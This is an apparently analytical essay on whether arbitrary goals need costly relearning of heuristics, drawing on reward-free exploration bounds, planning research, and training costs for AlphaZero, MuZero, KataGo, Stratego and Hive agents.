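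Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts only where the policy that collected the data leads, and improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state world it converged within 40,000 steps. But one improvement may not be enough. If there is a pit beside the reward and the data came from an agent that moved at random, the method will predict that going near the reward usually ends in the pit. A single improvement may then steer the agent away from a reward it could have reached safely.

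Zheng and colleagues compared seven methods on ten simulated robotics domains, with no training on the test rewards. These are the average scores of five methods on four of the domains. Scales differ between rows. TD-JEPA dates from 2025.

| Domain | TD-JEPA | ICVF | HILP | Forward-backward | One-step version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 316 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Four-legged robot | 461 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
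| Maze with teleporters | 4 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Moving a cube | 8 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |

The one-step version had a higher average than the original in eight of the ten domains, though several of those differences were tiny. No method was best in every domain. ICVF and HILP did relatively well in the maze and with the cube, where the task is to reach a particular configuration. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because such methods learn distances to goals. So even methods for preparing an agent for any reward suit some kinds of reward better than others.

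### How much exploration it takes to be ready for anything

Forward-backward learning assumes that someone has already collected good data. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data an agent would have to collect. In their setting, the agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to compute a good policy from the data it has already collected, without exploring further.

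Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall in total reward. Jin and colleagues proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to prepare for every possible reward, leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. They also proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. Learning for a single reward known in advance takes about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward takes at least about S times as many episodes.

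*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settled the remaining question about H for worlds whose transition rules can vary from step to step. In such worlds, preparing for every reward takes about H³S²A/ε² episodes, which is again S times the H³SA/ε² needed for one reward.

A gambling machine with ten levers illustrates where the factor comes from. Each lever drops a ball into one of 1,000 bins with its own probabilities. A player who knows what every bin pays only has to estimate the average payout of each lever, which is ten numbers. If the player will learn the payouts later, they have to estimate how likely each lever is to send the ball to each bin, which takes nearly 10,000 numbers. Jin and colleagues' proof uses a world built from many such machines.

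But this is the exploration needed to prepare for every possible reward. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers an agent that must do well on N tasks whose rewards it doesn't see while exploring. The paper's algorithm explores as if all rewards were zero, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It needs about log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and any algorithm needs at least about log(N) × H²SA/ε². *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that an agent that knows all M of its possible rewards in advance needs about log(M) × H³SA/ε². That is close to the best possible as long as log(M) is no larger than S.

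With 1,000 states, and ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, the results for step-varying worlds come to this:

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes, relative to one known reward |
|---|---|
| One known reward | 1 |
| 1,000 known rewards | about 7 |
| A million known rewards | about 14 |
| Every possible reward | about 1,000 |

For a rough sense of scale, take 10 actions, 20 steps per episode, at most 1 unit of reward per step and an acceptable shortfall of 1 unit. The formula then gives 80 million episodes for one known reward and 80 billion for all rewards.

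Millidge's claim that full flexibility requires far more experience is true in these worlds, but a great deal of flexibility requires relatively little. Training separately for a million rewards would take a million times as much experience as training for one, whereas sharing the experience takes only about 14 times as much. This factor grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards, so it reaches 1,000 only at about 10⁴³⁴ rewards, far more than anyone could specify one by one.

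The reward doesn't appear in any of these formulas. About H³SA/ε² episodes are enough for any single reward the agent is given, so the same upper limit on new experience applies to every reward. Some rewards will need far less, and the theorems don't rule out large differences below that limit. But they don't support the idea that odd goals take especially large amounts of experience to learn about.

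### What the bounds leave out

All of these results are for tabular worlds, where the agent learns about each state separately and nothing it discovers in one state applies to another. Learning this way is impractical for most problems. The Fifteen Puzzle, for example, has about 10 trillion reachable positions, so by these formulas an agent would need more than 10 trillion episodes to learn to reach even one target arrangement.

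Large worlds usually have structure that an agent can exploit. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies worlds whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the amount of exploration needed there is of order d³H⁶/ε², which depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. In such linear worlds, not knowing the reward may also add no difficulty, according to *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). The factor of S therefore applies to worlds represented as tables, and it would be a mistake to multiply the amount of training a modern AI system needs by the number of situations it might meet. The linear results also don't show that flexibility is easy to achieve in practice, because they assume the right features are known, and finding them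 may be most of the work.

The bigger omission for the orthogonality debate is that the bounds count episodes of experience but not the computation needed for planning. AlphaGo was given the rules of Go, so it had nothing to explore in this sense, but it still needed a great deal of training to acquire its heuristics. The objection from specialised heuristics is mainly about the computation this training requires, so theorems about exploration can't refute it.

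### Heuristics from ignoring constraints

The alignment researcher John Wentworth addressed the objection in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), asking how people can solve such varied problems if their heuristics are specialised. His example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. Most of these were one-off jobs, and the colleague did them decently without long training in each.

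Part of Wentworth's answer is that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, in which a planner drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide to the real one. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as an estimate of how far it has to go. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first ignore everything except their calendar and find a free hour, then think about which store to visit and how to keep the frozen food cold.

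The Fifteen Puzzle shows that relaxation can produce new heuristics but doesn't remove the work of building good ones. If tiles could slide through one another, each would need as many moves as its distance from its target square. Adding up those distances gives Felner and colleagues' simple estimate. Their much better table also comes from a relaxation, since it counts the moves of one group of tiles and ignores the moves of the others. But each new target needs a new table.

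Wentworth also argues that heuristics usually depend on the environment much more than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of cities. A busy person can sensibly plan a meeting, a holiday or a cinema visit by finding a free slot first, because time is the scarce resource in all three.

Some knowledge can be reused even in the corridor, where moving the reward seemed to change everything. The value of a cell is always 10 × 0.9ᵏ, where k is its distance from the rewarded end. A table of distances between cells would still be correct after the move, and the agent would only have to look up a different column. A heuristic that seems specific to one objective may therefore combine a fact about the environment with a small amount of information about the goal.

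However, most of Wentworth's examples change the destination but keep the same type of goal. Distances help less if the agent must visit every cell equally often or be as unpredictable as possible. Leon Lang, a commenter, made a similar qualification in a summary of the post, and added that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction only to someone who already has a good idea of how the problem divides up. Choosing which constraints to drop may itself take experience.

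*The Need for Different Domain-Independent Heuristics*, by Stone, Veloso and Blythe, tested three general rules for deciding when an automated planner should commit to an action. In a domain where actions could spoil the conditions for other actions, the eager rule of acting as soon as possible caused a huge amount of backtracking, while the more cautious rules worked well. In another domain, where one action achieved all the goals at once, the eager rule was the fastest. They concluded that no rule is best in every domain and that planners need a library of rules. This is some evidence against a single universal heuristic, but it fits Wentworth's view quite well, because the domains differed mostly in the side effects of their actions.

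*Machine Learning for Classical Planning* (Ferber, 2022), a doctoral thesis, compares generated and learned heuristics more directly. Classical planning covers problems with complete information and predictable actions, such as scheduling lifts or moving goods around a warehouse. Ferber trained neural networks on data from random walks to estimate the distance to the goal, and compared them with model-based planners. The planners work from a formal description of the actions and the goal, and many obtain heuristics by relaxation, for example by assuming that no action undoes the effects of another.

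The model-based planners generally outperformed the trained heuristics, which did better in only one domain, Storage. Ferber knew of only one earlier case, in the Spanner domain, where a learning-based planner had beaten the best model-based ones. This is good evidence for the first half of Wentworth's argument, because a fixed program could take a new goal, generate its own heuristics with almost no retraining, and outperform trained networks.

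The evidence on the second half is less favourable. Heuristics trained for one specific task were often better than heuristics trained for a whole domain, which suggests that specialisation still helps when the types of action stay the same. But tasks within a domain can differ in their objects and layout as well as their goals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the goal. Ferber also found no clear pattern for choosing among trained heuristics for a given task.

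Ferber deliberately used a modest amount of computation and contrasted this with the large team and enormous resources behind AlphaGo, so learning with more resources might have beaten the model-based planners more often. The planners also had the advantage of a complete and correct description of each problem, which someone had to write. Even with such a description, classical planning is EXPSPACE-complete: the hardest problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the description. No method of generating heuristics can make all of those problems easy. Wentworth accepts this limit and claims only that general-purpose search can handle a broad range of problems in a realistic environment.

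## Experiments: one algorithm trained afresh on each game

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind trained the same learning algorithm on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and in each game it produced a program that beat a leading opponent. They published enough detail to estimate how much computation it took to learn each new set of heuristics.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

The algorithm, AlphaZero, learns without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and a few related facts, such as the typical number of legal moves. Its neural network starts training with random weights.

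The network takes a board position and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a value v, which estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). AlphaGo used the same two kinds of heuristic.

Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the line. To choose which line to follow, the program has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves it has barely examined. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, which describes a smaller system of the same type, gives the rule as

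score = Q + 1.5 × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The simulation follows the move with the highest score.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 70 times, and that move has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.10. It has tried another move only 4 times, and that one has a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.05. Their scores are 0.21 and 0.35, so the next simulation tries the second move. That move's bonus shrinks with every visit, so the search will keep choosing it only if its average value stays high enough.

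After 800 simulations, the share of visits that each move received gives a new list of probabilities, π. This is usually better than p because the search has looked at the opponent's replies. The program picks a move using π, then does the same for the other side, and so plays a whole game against itself. The rules determine the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

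l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third penalises very large weights.

For example, suppose the network gave three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimated the value at 0.2. The search then ran 160, 560 and 80 simulations on them, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the player went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 1.14, and would fall to 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. Training therefore raises the value estimate and shifts probability toward the second move. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, which provide better targets for further training. Training AlphaZero took 700,000 updates, each on 4,096 positions.

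Silver and colleagues used the same loss function and nearly all the same settings for every game. But they trained a separate instance for each game, starting from random weights, so the shogi network could use nothing the chess network had learned. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, so only the procedure is general. In *AlphaZero*, a blog post about the project, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

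### The cost of each game

The 2017 paper lists AlphaZero's training time and the number of games it played against itself. AlphaZero played these games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. The last two rows are the number of chips multiplied by the training hours.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
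| Thinking time per move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| TPU-hours in total | 45,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| TPU-seconds per game played | 3.7 | 9.0 | 29.1 |

Another 64 second-generation TPUs updated the networks, which adds only about 1% to the number of chips.

The 2018 *Science* version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives the same training times for chess and shogi but raises the time for Go to 13 days and the number of Go games to 140 million. Yamashita (2019) pointed out the increase in games on a computer Go mailing list, in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, and asked whether it was a typo. The hardware was nearly the same, with 5,000 first-generation TPUs still generating games and 16 second-generation TPUs, down from 64, updating the network. On these figures, Go took 1.56 million TPU-hours,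 about nine times the earlier number and 35 times as much as chess.

In the 2017 paper, the Go network took 8 hours and 165,000 updates to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. In the 2018 paper, it took 30 hours but only 74,000 updates. The change probably wasn't a typo, since the 2018 figures look like they come from a new run in which the program played about 200 games between updates instead of 30.

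The compute needed also depends on the level of skill required. AlphaZero first overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours, or 20,000 TPU-hours. It overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in about 2 hours, or 10,000 TPU-hours, although shogi is the more complex game. Overtaking the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo took 150,000 TPU-hours in the later run. The compute needed to retrain one algorithm varied fifteenfold across these three board games. However, some of the opponents may have been easier to overtake than others, so these numbers are a poor guide to how hard each game is to learn.

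### How much play it takes to repay the training

After training, AlphaZero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs. The 45,000 TPU-hours spent on chess training would run that machine for 11,250 hours, or about 15 months. In the earlier formula, R equals n × c only after 675,000 moves at a minute each. An agent that needed to play just one three-hour game of chess would use 45,000 TPU-hours to learn and 12 to play. For Go, using the 2018 figures, the program would have to play for more than 44 years to use as much computation as it did in training.

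Relearning on this scale can therefore make sense for a fixed final goal, but hardly ever for a passing objective.

AlphaZero's training produced very selective heuristics. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none. In the 2018 matches, it beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time.

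But counting positions doesn't measure computation. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads in 2017 and can't use TPUs, while each AlphaZero evaluation ran a large neural network on these specialised chips. The position counts are good evidence that AlphaZero chose better positions to examine, but not that it used less computation. Stockfish's heuristics also came from decades of work by programmers and strong players, which TPU-hours don't include, and AlphaZero replaced much of that work with retraining.

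### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows from each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. Their program, MuZero, learns its own model of what its actions lead to. The model has three parts:

- a representation function that turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state;
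- a dynamics function that takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function that takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search then works much as before, but moves from one predicted hidden state to the next. In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, runs its model through the same actions for five steps, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss adds up the errors in reward, value and move probabilities over those steps. MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the predicted states.

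MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same algorithm set a record average score on 57 Atari games, which don't come with rules that a planner could use.

MuZero's hidden states need to represent only what helps predict reward, value or moves, so they can leave out parts of the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the model has much less to learn. But the model might then lack facts that a new objective depends on, as in Millidge's example of deep Q-learning. MuZero's learning algorithm works in many more environments than AlphaZero's, but a trained copy of MuZero may have a less reusable world model, since AlphaZero at least keeps the exact rules.

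For each board game, 1,000 third-generation TPUs played games and 16 updated the network. The paper doesn't report how long these runs lasted, so their total compute is unknown. For each Atari game, 32 TPUs played and 8 trained the network for 12 hours, a total of 480 TPU-hours. That is about a hundredth of the TPU-hours AlphaZero used for chess, though on newer chips. Each Atari game still required 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play.

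MuZero had the same training budget for every Atari game, so its scores indicate how well one learner handles different objectives. Schrittwieser and colleagues used a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero beat the human in 51 of the 57 games, with a best score of more than 28,000% in Time Pilot. In the other six it scored between −101% and 22%. One of the six was Montezuma's Revenge, where it got no points. That game requires a long series of correct moves before the player scores anything, so a learner that explores mostly by chance may never receive a reward.

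This is some of the better evidence that the difficulty of relearning can depend on the objective. The human tester scored 4,753 points in Montezuma's Revenge, so the game is far from impossible for someone who only wants points. By Arbital's standard, then, the goal's difficulty doesn't fully explain MuZero's failure. But two earlier learning algorithms scored more than 2,000 points each, so not every learner faces the obstacle that MuZero did. The result counts against treating any one algorithm as equally good for all goals, but it doesn't show that agents with this goal must be less capable.

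### Cheaper self-play

The drop in training compute is clearest in Go, because several groups repeated AlphaZero's method. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 V100 graphics chips for about two weeks. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that KataGo surpassed ELF's final model after 19 days on about 27 of the same chips. KataGo therefore used roughly 12,300 chip-hours to ELF's 650,000, about 50 times fewer. The comparison with AlphaZero is less certain. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's Go run took about 41 TPU-years, but the two published durations for that run imply about 19 and 178.

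To find out what made KataGo's training more efficient, Wu removed one component at a time and estimated how much longer training then took to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Training time multiplied by | Go-specific? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves | 1.37 | no |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted visits from the training targets | 1.25 | no |
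| Giving each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 | no |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | no |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 | yes |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 | yes |

The general improvements multiply to a speedup of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. A factor of about 5.5 remains unexplained. Wu suspects that the test runs understate the benefits because they lasted only two days, and that differences in infrastructure account for some of the rest.

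The general and specific methods overlap somewhat. Wu notes that predicting who will own each point is an example of a broader idea, which is to train a network to predict the parts of an outcome as well as the outcome itself. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, it then gets feedback about that corner as well as about the loss.

A technique that helps in one game may not help in another. In Go, games are long and each provides only one result to learn from, so it helps to search thoroughly on some moves and quickly on the rest, which lets the program finish more games. When Braun tried a similar scheme in chess, where games are shorter, 43% of the planned search effort went to quick searches on moves that the training procedure didn't use as main examples. Nothing indicated that the extra games made up for this, and Braun went back to searching every recorded move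 equally. Braun also considered tuning the chess system on small Go boards to save money, but concluded that the settings were unlikely to transfer.

The final system learned chess from random weights in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. It played 3.25 million games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million, and reached a rating of 3,251 Elo when it searched 100,000 times per move. That was still roughly 400 points below the top rating in the Stockfish 13 benchmark, a gap at which the stronger player's expected score is about 91%, so $43.20 does not buy AlphaZero's skill at chess. Without any search, the network's first choice of move rated only 1,658, so much of the system's strength depends on computation that it has to repeat at every move.

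The $43.20 also covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to the final design, which included several earlier training campaigns and many ideas that didn't work. Braun describes it as the price of running the recipe, not of discovering it. For a new objective without an existing recipe, engineering could cost much more than retraining.

### Learning from less experience

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the experience needed to learn Atari games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, they trained EfficientZero, a modified MuZero, on two hours of play per game. Its median score was 109% of the human level and its mean was 194%. DQN, the original deep Q-learning system, needed 500 times as much data to reach similar averages. They also calculate that a professional playing five games of Go a day would need 11,500 years to play as many games as AlphaZero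 did in its 2017 training run.

EfficientZero's three main changes are not specific to any game. First, it learns to make its predicted next hidden state match the one computed from the actual next screen. Second, it predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to tell on which frame the point will be lost. Third, it uses the learned model to correct value estimates based on old play, since the current policy might have acted differently.

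The first of these changes partly addresses the problem with MuZero's world model. Every new screen provides hundreds of numbers to predict even when the score doesn't change, so training can teach the model facts that aren't directly about reward. A later version, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), extended the approach to continuous control, in which actions are quantities, such as how hard to turn a joint, rather than choices from a list.

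Learning from less experience may not reduce computation, because a learner can get more from the same data by training on it repeatedly. MuZero's data-saving variant trained on each recorded state about 20 times as often as the standard version. This makes sense for a robot, which acts slowly and can break, but there is little reason to do it in chess, where another game takes a few chip-seconds.

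DreamerV3, an algorithm that practises inside a learned world model, mainly reduces engineering work. Learning algorithms have many settings, such as the size of each update, and researchers often have to retune them for each task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025, used the same settings for DreamerV3 across tasks with camera images or joint positions as input, continuous or discrete actions, and two or three dimensions. The method includes rescaling quantities so that a task worth thousands of points and a task worth one point produce updates of similar size.

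According to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), DreamerV3 succeeded on more than 150 tasks with fixed settings and collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human guidance. However, it did so only occasionally, which *TransDreamerV3* suggests may be due to weak long-term memory. With fixed settings, nobody has to retune the algorithm for a new task, but it still has to train on each one and may not learn them all equally well.

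### Games with hidden information

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent which is which. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and good players have to bluff. Before 2025, an industrial project had spent millions of dollars on computation without surpassing the best human players.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did so for a few thousand dollars. Their system, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. The main training run used 16 H100 graphics chips for a week, and training another network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces used 4 chips for four days, for a total of about 3,100 chip-hours.

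The main run used about a 500th of the earlier project's computation and a 30th of its games. If those figures are right, learning more from each game accounts for a factor of 30, and using less computation per game accounts for a factor of about 17. Most of the learning methods appear to be general. The central one makes large updates that are cautious by default early in training, and smaller, less restrained ones later, which stops the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other's latest strategy. With the same techniques, the researchers also set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and beat the leading players of a smaller variant of Stratego.

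Much of the saving in processing came from a simulator the team wrote specially for Stratego, which implements the game's complicated rules against chasing. The team also split the game into two learning problems, arranging the pieces and moving them, and used a different network and settings for each. A new game would require comparable work.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success with an online strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned only from wins and losses, in a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames per second on one chip.

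Both projects saved time by choosing which moves to train on based on how much better or worse they turned out than expected. This made each round of learning about 2.5 times faster in Stratego and halved the time needed in Generals.io. Speedups in two games are more convincing evidence of a general improvement than a speedup in one would be, especially given what happened when Braun borrowed a method from Go.

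### How far the cost has fallen

These are the approximate training budgets, leaving out development and testing.

| System | Game | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 figures | Chess | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 45,000 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 figures | Go | 5,000 first-generation TPUs | 1,560,000 |
| ELF OpenGo | Go | 2,000 V100s | 650,000 |
| KataGo | Go | about 27 V100s | 12,300 |
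| MuZero | One Atari game | 40 third-generation TPUs | 480 |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 16 H100s, then 4 | 3,100 |
| Straka and colleagues | Generals.io | 4 graphics chips | 670 |
| Braun | Chess | 8 RTX 4070 SUPERs | 480 |

An H100 does much more computation in an hour than a first-generation TPU, and the systems reached different levels of play. The most useful comparisons are therefore the two within a single game, which give factors of about 50 for Go and about 500 for Stratego.

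It is hard to say exactly how much of this is due to better general algorithms. In Wu's measurements, general methods account for about 58% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, where each halving counts equally. For Stratego the figure is about 55% if general methods get all the credit for needing fewer games and game-specific methods get all the credit for more efficient processing, which is a crude division. General learning methods have clearly improved a lot, but engineers still make large gains by fitting a system to its game.

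More efficient training hasn't always reduced the total compute used. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks trained for more than 15,000 V100-equivalent days, about 29 times as much compute as the original. Reaching a given level of skill took less compute than before, but developers used much of the saving to reach a higher level.

### Why games are unusually easy to relearn

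All of these systems practised in environments that generate experience very quickly. Ataraxos learned from 208 billion game steps, which a simulator running at 10 million steps per second can produce in less than six hours. If each step took one second of real time, they would take about 6,600 years. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast and accurate simulators. MuZero doesn't need to be given the rules, but it does need an environment where it can practise for billions of frames. EfficientZero learned each game from two hours of play, which is the best evidence that relearning might also be practical outside simulators, although these were simple video games.

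Games also provide exact scores, and Braun's project showed by accident how much that matters. To save computation, an earlier version of the chess system searched less in very long games and left their final positions out of the training data. The network then learned little about how to finish off a winning position, so more games reached the maximum length without a result. The system labelled those games with its own rough estimate of who was ahead. These unreliable labels made the network worse, and it then finished even fewer games. At the worst point, about 30% of games reached the maximum length without a result, and more than a third of new training examples had an estimated result instead of a real one. For many real-world goals, a learner may only ever have estimates to train on.

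The experiments also change the environment and the objective together. Moving from chess to Go changes the pieces, the rules, the board and the way to win. Nobody in these projects took a trained chess player and had it relearn the same game with the aim of losing all its pieces. That would test the objection from heuristics more directly. The theoretical results suggest that such a player would need somewhat less training, because it could keep what it had learned about how the pieces move. The figures for separate games may therefore overstate how much training a new goal requires in a familiar environment.

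On the other hand, people designed these games to be played, and a game survives only if its players can improve with practice. Arbitrary goals haven't been selected this way. Humans had already found chess, Go and Stratego learnable, so an algorithm's success at them is little evidence of how much training the average possible goal would take.

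## Design audits: what people still engineer for each domain

AlphaZero's training budgets don't include the work people did before each run. A new game can reuse whatever worked for chess, shogi and Go alike, but someone has to redo any work that was specific to one game.

### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge about each game that they built into AlphaZero:

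- The network's inputs and outputs are grids that match the board.
- The search has the exact rules, including when a game ends and how to score it.
- The rules also determine some special inputs, such as castling rights and repeated positions in chess, and the format of the moves, such as putting a captured piece back on the board in shogi.
- The typical number of legal moves determines how much random noise the program adds to its move probabilities in training.
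- Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length count as draws, and Go games that do so get a score under a standard set of rules.

The network receives a position as a stack of planes, each a grid the size of the board. In chess, one plane marks the player's pawns and another marks the opponent's knights.

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes for one position | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| Planes for the last eight positions | 16 | 112 | 360 |
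| Other planes, such as castling rights | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Total planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the network can choose from | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

Shogi needs 21 times as many planes as Go because it has many kinds of piece and lets players reuse the ones they capture. The number of planes is a poor guide to how hard a game is to learn, since Go has the simplest encoding of the three but took the most training.

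The noise makes self-play more varied. Its setting is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, and a lower value concentrates the noise on fewer moves. All three values are roughly inversely proportional to the number of legal moves. Multiplying the two gives about 10 for chess (0.3 × 35) and about 8 for Go (0.03 × 250), so a program could set the noise by counting the legal moves.

Some of the other choices made little difference. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same. They also stopped rotating and reflecting the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples, as the earlier program AlphaGo Zero had done. AlphaZero still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

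However, AlphaZero also reused search settings that an automated procedure had tuned for AlphaGo Zero. It applied them to chess and shogi without retuning, so the list of game knowledge doesn't include the work of finding them.

MuZero needed larger adjustments because it had to learn video games as well. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 800 simulations per move in board games but only 50 in Atari. It learned to predict the final result in board games, while in Atari it learned from the rewards of the next ten steps plus an estimate of later rewards. This second difference comes from the objective, because a board game gives its only reward at the end and most Atari games award points throughout.

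### Marcus's objection

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) disputes DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. He describes a system's abilities as the product of its experience and three built-in components: algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge. He argues that the built-in components contribute much to the abilities of AlphaZero and its predecessors. Programmers supplied the tree search and chose convolutional networks, which can recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. Most of the AlphaGo Zero team knew Go well, and one member was a former European champion.

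Marcus contrasts these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no rules and no tree search. He suspects the Atari system would have failed at Go, and concludes that these programs did better partly because of their extra structure. He expects other tasks to need different structure, such as geometric concepts for understanding three-dimensional scenes, or a grasp of other people's intentions for building coalitions.

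One reply is that the game-specific knowledge is small and mechanical. Most of it restates the rules as network input, and Silver and colleagues report that training worked well with many reasonable encodings. The tree search and the convolutional network took far more ingenuity, but all three games share them. This shared work doesn't count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because it is the same for every goal.

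This reply works only for goals that suit the shared structure. Chess, shogi and Go are all two-player games without chance or hidden information, and Marcus is right that success at them is weaker evidence for tasks that resemble them less. He also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's systems had. MuZero, released the following year, only partly supports his prediction. It added machinery for learning a model and kept the tree search, but it no longer needed the rules to plan.

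### A new game without a board

Hive is a better test of whether encoding the rules is mechanical, because it has no board. Players take turns placing or moving hexagonal tiles, and the first to surround the opponent's queen bee wins. In *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning for Game Engines*, De Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to Hive to create AZ-Hive.

They first had to fit Hive's hexagonal tiles into a square array, so they skewed the axes to give each cell six neighbours. They then devised five ways to describe the tiles, some of which leave out information. One treats every tile except the queen as the same. Moves can also be encoded in more than one way. Naming the tile and its destination in the array gives 7,436 possible moves, while replacing the destination with a neighbouring tile and a side gives 1,694. The rules of Hive allow all of these encodings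 but don't determine which will lead to the fastest learning.

De Goede and colleagues trained each version for up to four hours on one consumer graphics card and tested it against a player that moved at random. When moves named a destination in the array, the team's original description of the tiles, which gives each player's kinds of tile a number from 1 to 10 and joins the digits where tiles are stacked, did best. When moves named a neighbouring tile, versions using that description hardly improved with training, and a description that marked the two queens separately did best. An engineer therefore has to choose the descriptions of tiles and moves together. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each test had only 50 games and each average came from at most five training runs.

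The AZ-Hive engine entered in a tournament had a rating of 1,063 after 24 hours of training, compared with 778 for random play and 1,355 for a conventional search program. With those ratings, AZ-Hive would score about 16% against the conventional program. It trained for a day on one graphics card, whereas AlphaZero used 45,000 TPU-hours for chess, so its low rating could be due to a poor encoding, too little training, or both.

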